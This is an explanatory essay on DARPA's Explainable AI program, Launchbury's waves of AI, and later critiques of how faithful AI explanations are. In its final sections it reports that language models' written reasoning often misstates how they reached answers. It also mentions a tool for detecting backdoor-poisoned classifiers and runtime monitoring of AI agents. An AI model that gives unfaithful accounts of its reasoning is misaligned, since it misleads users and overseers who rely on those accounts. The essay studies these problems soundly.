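Launchbury's judgment of reasoning has aged worse than any other part of his account. Systems descended from statistical learning now prove major mathematical theorems. They also do well on ARC-AGI-3, a test from March 2026 in which a system has to explore an interactive environment, work out what matters and plan, without being told the rules or the goal.

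OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects the model to the test. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credited the harness for the higher score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapted setup. The gap matters for comparing models, but even 62.7% is incompatible with "minimal" reasoning.

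The complaint about reliability has held up better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares how often AI agents can succeed with how consistently they do. If an agent completes a task on 80% of attempts, each independent of the others, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The first number describes the agent's capability, and the second is closer to what someone who depends on it experiences.

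The researchers found that reliability had improved less than accuracy. Even among the latest models, reliability had risen only moderately on one set of tasks and barely at all on another. Larger models were generally more robust and gave more accurate confidence estimates, but were often less consistent. These results date from February 2026, before Astra, so they may understate the reliability of current systems.

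Manipulated inputs also remain a problem. Matt Turek, then deputy director of I2O, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that a specially designed sticker could make a system mistake a tank for a school bus. By then, DARPA had funded new defenses and given some of them to other parts of the Defense Department. In the 2026 reliability study, rewording a request still affected many models. Rewording is a much milder test than a deliberate attack, so attackers could probably cause worse failures.

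Launchbury's complaint about data still applies to training, which takes enormous amounts, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) includes dependence on data and computing power among the weaknesses of large language models. But a trained system can often take on a new task with very little data. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles with only a few examples each. The best entry in its 2026 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The contrast with a child who learns from one or two examples is now less clear, although the child also needs far less experience beforehand.

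AI models' explanations have improved more in appearance than in substance. A current model that can read images will explain that an animal is a cat because of its ears, paws and fur. Launchbury asked for this answer, but it may not describe the calculation that led to the label. The January 2026 HCAI paper still lists poor interpretability as a weakness of language models.

### Second wave or third?

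Launchbury's scheme defined waves both by how systems are built and by what they can do. Whether today's models belong to the second wave depends on which criterion is used.

If AI systems are classified by how they are built, large language models belong to the second wave, because engineers still train statistical models on huge amounts of data. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) placed ChatGPT there for that reason. It reserved the third wave for systems that learn on their own in real time, reason at a high level and ground their concepts in reality as well as language.

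The case for the third wave starts from the abilities that Prabhakar's slides describe: constructing explanatory models, learning and reasoning while meeting new tasks, and communicating naturally with people. The slides do not specify how engineers should achieve these abilities. Current language models plainly communicate naturally, and ARC-AGI-3 tests how systems handle new tasks.

There is now some evidence of explanatory models as well. ARC Prize reported that Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the test environments as it worked, recording the positions and lengths of mechanisms and which controls moved them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, took this as vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He also cautioned that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems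 with open-ended real-world tasks.

Turek had discussed a possible connection between the two waves in 2024. He explained that supporters of scaling believe a system can keep getting better at predicting the next word only by building a model of the world the words describe. If so, statistical learning at a large enough scale could produce third-wave abilities without anyone designing them in. Turek was skeptical that this would guarantee human-level intelligence. Astra makes it considerably more plausible that such training can at least lead to systems that build useful models, though it does not settle the question of human-level intelligence.

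Much of the third wave has probably arrived by a route Launchbury did not describe. He expected new kinds of models to overcome the limits of statistical learning, but systems built on statistical learning have overcome several of those limits. The main things still missing are dependable behavior and explanations that people can check, both of which he wanted as a specialist in verification.

Launchbury returned to the waves in a 2023 talk, *The Trajectory of AI*, after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote in the abstract that people were making "many crazy claims" about language models, and he offered the waves as a way to understand the models and discuss how to use them. He did not identify the claims in the abstract or assign the models to a wave. His company, Galois, has since taken a clearer position, though not necessarily his own. Its *AI + formal methods* describes AI as neither reliable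 nor trustworthy by itself and proposes pairing it with mathematical proof that its critical outputs are correct. This resembles the combination of learning and logic that Launchbury hoped for in 2017, except that the logic checks the learned system from outside.

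## The Explainable AI program

Launchbury wanted third-wave systems to give reasons for their conclusions. DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) pursued part of that goal using the machine learning of the day. It began with the practical problem that people must judge when to rely on a learned system whose reasons they cannot see. An intelligence analyst, for example, receives recommendations from software that has searched huge collections of images, video and text, and many of the recommendations are false alarms. An operator who sends an autonomous aircraft on a mission then has to decide which missions to give it next.

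*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) defines explainable AI as AI that can give a user its rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and a sense of how it will behave. The program was for people who depend on a system's output, rather than the engineers who build it. Gunning's 2016 briefing for bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists one more aim, qualified with "perhaps", of showing users how to correct the system's mistakes.

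David Gunning, the program manager, had degrees in computer science and cognitive psychology. On an earlier tour at DARPA, he had managed the project that produced Siri. DARPA formulated the Explainable AI program in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Gunning returned to DARPA that December, so either he started on the program at once or someone else had already begun. DARPA briefed bidders in August 2016, and research began in May 2017. The first formal evaluations took place in fall 2018, and the program ended in 2021, so its results all came after Launchbury had left.

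### Three ways to produce an explanation

The first strategy, deep explanation, is to change a neural network or add a second one so that the system can give reasons. Before the program began, *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) described a system that names a bird's species and writes a sentence to justify the answer. Several of the researchers worked at Berkeley, which later led one of the program's teams.

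A classifier that is right 84% of the time predicts which of 200 species a photograph shows. A language network then writes a sentence, using both the image and the predicted species. Training rewards sentences that resemble people's descriptions of the same photograph. It also rewards sentences that identify the species. A separate program reads only the sentence s and estimates the probability that it describes the correct species C:

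reward = p(C | s)

A sentence about a large bird with a white neck and a black back should earn a low reward, because it fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. Mentioning the grebe's red eye should raise the reward. The program that judged the sentences identified the species from only 22% of new sentences written by people, though many of those sentences fit several species. Hendricks and colleagues still found the program good enough for training.

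Another strategy was to use interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow. Gunning and Aha's early examples include Bayesian rule lists, which Cynthia Rudin of Duke University helped develop. Rudin later criticized the program's assumptions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a three-rule model that uses age and past crimes to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A simplified version might predict an arrest for anyone with more than three past crimes, then for anyone under 21 with at least one, and no arrest for everyone else. A 20-year-old with one past crime could see which rule applied and why.

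Rudin reports that the three-rule model is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in US courts that requires more than 130 pieces of information. A model with fewer inputs also has fewer opportunities for clerical error. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error, compared with about 2% for a form with two entries.

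In model induction, researchers leave the original system unchanged, test how it responds to different inputs, and fit a simpler model to the results. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives the following scores to four versions of one street scene and reports a pedestrian when the score is above 0.5.

| Clothing | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Far | 0.45 |
| Dark | Near | 0.60 |
| Bright | Far | 0.80 |
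| Bright | Near | 0.95 |

The formula 0.45 + 0.35 × bright + 0.15 × near, where each word is 1 if true and 0 if false, reproduces all four scores. It also explains why the detector missed the distant pedestrian in dark clothing, who would have been detected in brighter clothing.

When either of two changes would have led to a different outcome, an explanation has to choose between them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes this difficulty in the work of the Charles River Analytics team, which used model induction. The paper compares it to a philosophers' example in which some flowers die because neither the gardener nor the Queen of England watered them. Either could have saved the flowers, but only the gardener's failure seems to explain their death. Druce and colleagues knew of no general way to automate that judgment.

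### The trade-off between accuracy and explainability

DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods were usually the hardest to explain, and it hoped to find methods that were both accurate and easy to explain. Its chart of existing methods put deep learning at the top for accuracy and at the bottom for explainability, with decision trees at the opposite extreme. The axes had no units, and DARPA labeled the explainability scale "notional".

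Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and called a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped much more, because they allowed the researchers to find and correct errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also finds no scientific evidence of a general trade-off, although making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat.

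These criticisms of the chart are fair, but Rudin's case is strongest for structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or number of arrests. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision but argues that vision models can be made more interpretable without losing accuracy. XAI mostly dealt with images, video and simulated vehicles, where DARPA's assumption was more reasonable than as a general rule.

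The program found that explanation methods could improve accuracy. Berkeley's Guided Zoom checks whether a network bases its answer on the same kind of evidence it used in training. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The underlying model was still a deep network, so these gains do not show that a transparent model could have matched its accuracy.

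### How the program tested explanations

Of the eleven teams that developed systems, five worked on data analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. The analytics systems classified events or answered questions about images, video and text, while the autonomy systems learned by trial and error to act in games and simulations. Gunning had told bidders to expect $800,000 to $2 million a year per team, which implies roughly $9 million to $22 million a year for all eleven.

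A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the program, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommended measuring how well the person and the machine work together, rather than testing either alone. They also saw promise in asking users to predict the AI's decisions and then interviewing them. The Naval Research Laboratory, where David Aha led the work, was the independent evaluator.

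The evaluation plan had four conditions:

- the new system with its explanations turned off
- the same system with full explanations
- the same system with partial explanations, to find out which parts helped
- a leading conventional system that could not explain itself

Comparing the first two shows what the explanations contribute, because the system is otherwise the same. A comparison with the conventional system shows whether making a system explainable has reduced its performance.

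| Measure | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether users found the explanation clear and useful |
| Mental model | Whether users understood the system and could predict its behavior |
| Task performance | Whether users made better decisions |
| Trust | Whether users knew when to rely on the system and when not to |
| Correctability | Whether users could find and correct errors, for "extra credit" |

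The program needed several measures because users may like an explanation that teaches them nothing.

### What the user studies found

In 2019, when only early results were available, Gunning and Aha described how a Rutgers team had explained a model's decisions by choosing a few examples that best represented what it had learned. In experiments, these examples helped people reason more accurately about the model when the images were unfamiliar, and judge how far to trust it when the images were familiar.

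By the time of Turek's slides, about 12,700 people had taken part in the program's studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. This was a substantial body of evidence, given that MIT Lincoln Laboratory has reported that researchers often do not test explainable AI on people. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse.

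In one study, Rutgers and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples to explain how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had a good mental model of the algorithm, but this result does not show that they made better diagnoses.

Oregon State's experiments show that the effect of explanations depends heavily on how people use them. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an AI-controlled tank choose which quarter of a game board to attack. They tried to predict each of 14 decisions and, at the end, described how they thought the AI worked. One group received no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight where the AI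 is focusing. A third saw bars showing the AI's predicted reward for each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions than the group without explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports a p-value of .005, which means that a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 such experiments if the explanations had no effect. But predictions of the AI's next move were highly inconsistent in every group, and there was no evidence that they improved with experience.

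In a later study, two groups looked for flaws in a different game-playing AI. Both received the same explanations, but one also followed a procedure adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews, in which they predicted what would happen, watched the game, and described what had happened and why. This group reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 in the other group. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is a form of teaching.

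### Brittle agents and wrong mental models

The Charles River team found that some systems had no meaningful reasons for their choices. They trained an agent to play Amidar, a 1980s video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to play cleverly, sometimes turning into a side street just before an enemy reached it. But the team's software could not produce a sensible explanation of the agent's choices.

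The team then suspected that the problem was in the agent rather than the explanation software. When they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player, the agent's score fell sharply each time. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and doesn't know what to do if the scene changes.

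The problem appeared in more than one game, and every training method they tried was prone to it, though varied training helped. After training on 10,000 variants of another game, an agent using a method called PPO coped with 90% of new variants, while one using DQN, the method behind the Amidar player, coped with 80%.

The team's final user study had a more encouraging result. People played a small StarCraft II game in which they could hand some of the work to an AI agent. The researchers had designed the agent to fail under certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After seeing explanations, participants understood the agent better and scored higher. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left so that the agent would keep working. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

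Even so, wrong mental models were hard to correct. Some participants dismissed the agent after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because a person would never fail that way. Many described the agent in human terms, for example as scared of big enemies. The team had to guide people through contrasting examples and have them read explanations aloud. The researchers had also made the agent fail according to clear rules, so its failures were probably easier to explain than the Amidar agent's.

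### Whether explanations are faithful

An explanation can convince a user without describing what the model computed. Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

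Even if an explanatory model matched all of another model's predictions, it could still misrepresent how that model makes them. For example, if a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, a second model could make similar predictions using race and wrongly suggest that the first one uses it too. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical for the same photograph of a dog.

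Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged part of this limitation. They distinguished introspection, which describes how a network reached its answer, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence supports it. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who do not know how vision systems work. But their training method does not check whether the classifier used the grebe's red eye. Even if the classifier had recognized grebes by the water around them, the system could have written about the eye.

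The program's evaluation plan partly answers this objection because it judged explanations by their effects on users. If people can predict a system's failures after reading its explanations, the explanations must contain some true information about the system. This is a better test than asking users whether they are satisfied, but it covers only the situations in the study, so a misleading explanation may pass and then fail in other situations.

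Some teams also tried to base explanations on a network's internal workings. Raytheon BBN's team, which included MIT researchers, matched individual artificial neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Their system could then generate the explanation that an object was a bicycle because it had both. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a later program update, also shows an "audit trail" of the most active path through a network. These methods come closer to introspection, though a strongly active neuron does not necessarily determine the answer.

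### The 2026 critique

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has failed at its main goal of helping users decide when to trust AI. The paper credits DARPA with turning explainable AI into a formal field, but blames the program for making after-the-fact explanations mainstream and interpretable models an afterthought.

In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even with explanations, which did not help the clinicians notice the bias. In other research, people trusted meaningless placebo explanations about as much as real ones. These findings conflict with Turek's conclusion that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Training may account for some of the difference, since the Charles River and Oregon State teams got their best results when they guided people through the explanations.

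Afroogh and colleagues also make a logical argument against using one model to explain another. If the second model is completely faithful to the first, people can understand the first one too, and the second is superfluous. If it is not completely faithful, a third model must explain the gap between them, and so on without end. This standard is too strict, because an approximation can be useful without another model to explain it, provided people know where it fails. Rudin's objection is more serious, because users often do not know where an approximation fails.

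Large language models make the problem more urgent because they produce fluent explanations of their own answers. Afroogh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. In a study of news claims, 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct judgments about reliability. Checking whether the stated reasons are true would catch those errors, but a true reason might still not be the one the model used.

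Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer that second question by working out how a network's neurons, layers and other components carry out a computation. Afroogh and colleagues support this work for developers but doubt that it can give ordinary users explanations they understand. One medical study they describe shows how hard it is to check even a simpler method. Researchers highlighted the words that seemed to matter most to a model that assigned brain-scan protocols. Removing those words sharply reduced the model's performance, so it did depend on them. Yet experts found that the highlighted words often left out the medically decisive facts. This could mean that the method described the model badly or that the model relied on the wrong words.

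Developers have probably gained more from explanation tools than the end users DARPA meant to help. Turek's slides include a Carnegie Mellon tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which someone has secretly trained to give wrong answers when a trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool had done better than automated systems alone.

For end users, Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test and certify AI systems, much as doctors relied on trials of acetaminophen without fully understanding how it works. For AI agents that choose their own tools and actions, they also want tamper-resistant records and controls that operate while the agent runs. They call this approach verification, but it relies mainly on testing and monitoring rather than the mathematical proofs used in Launchbury's field.
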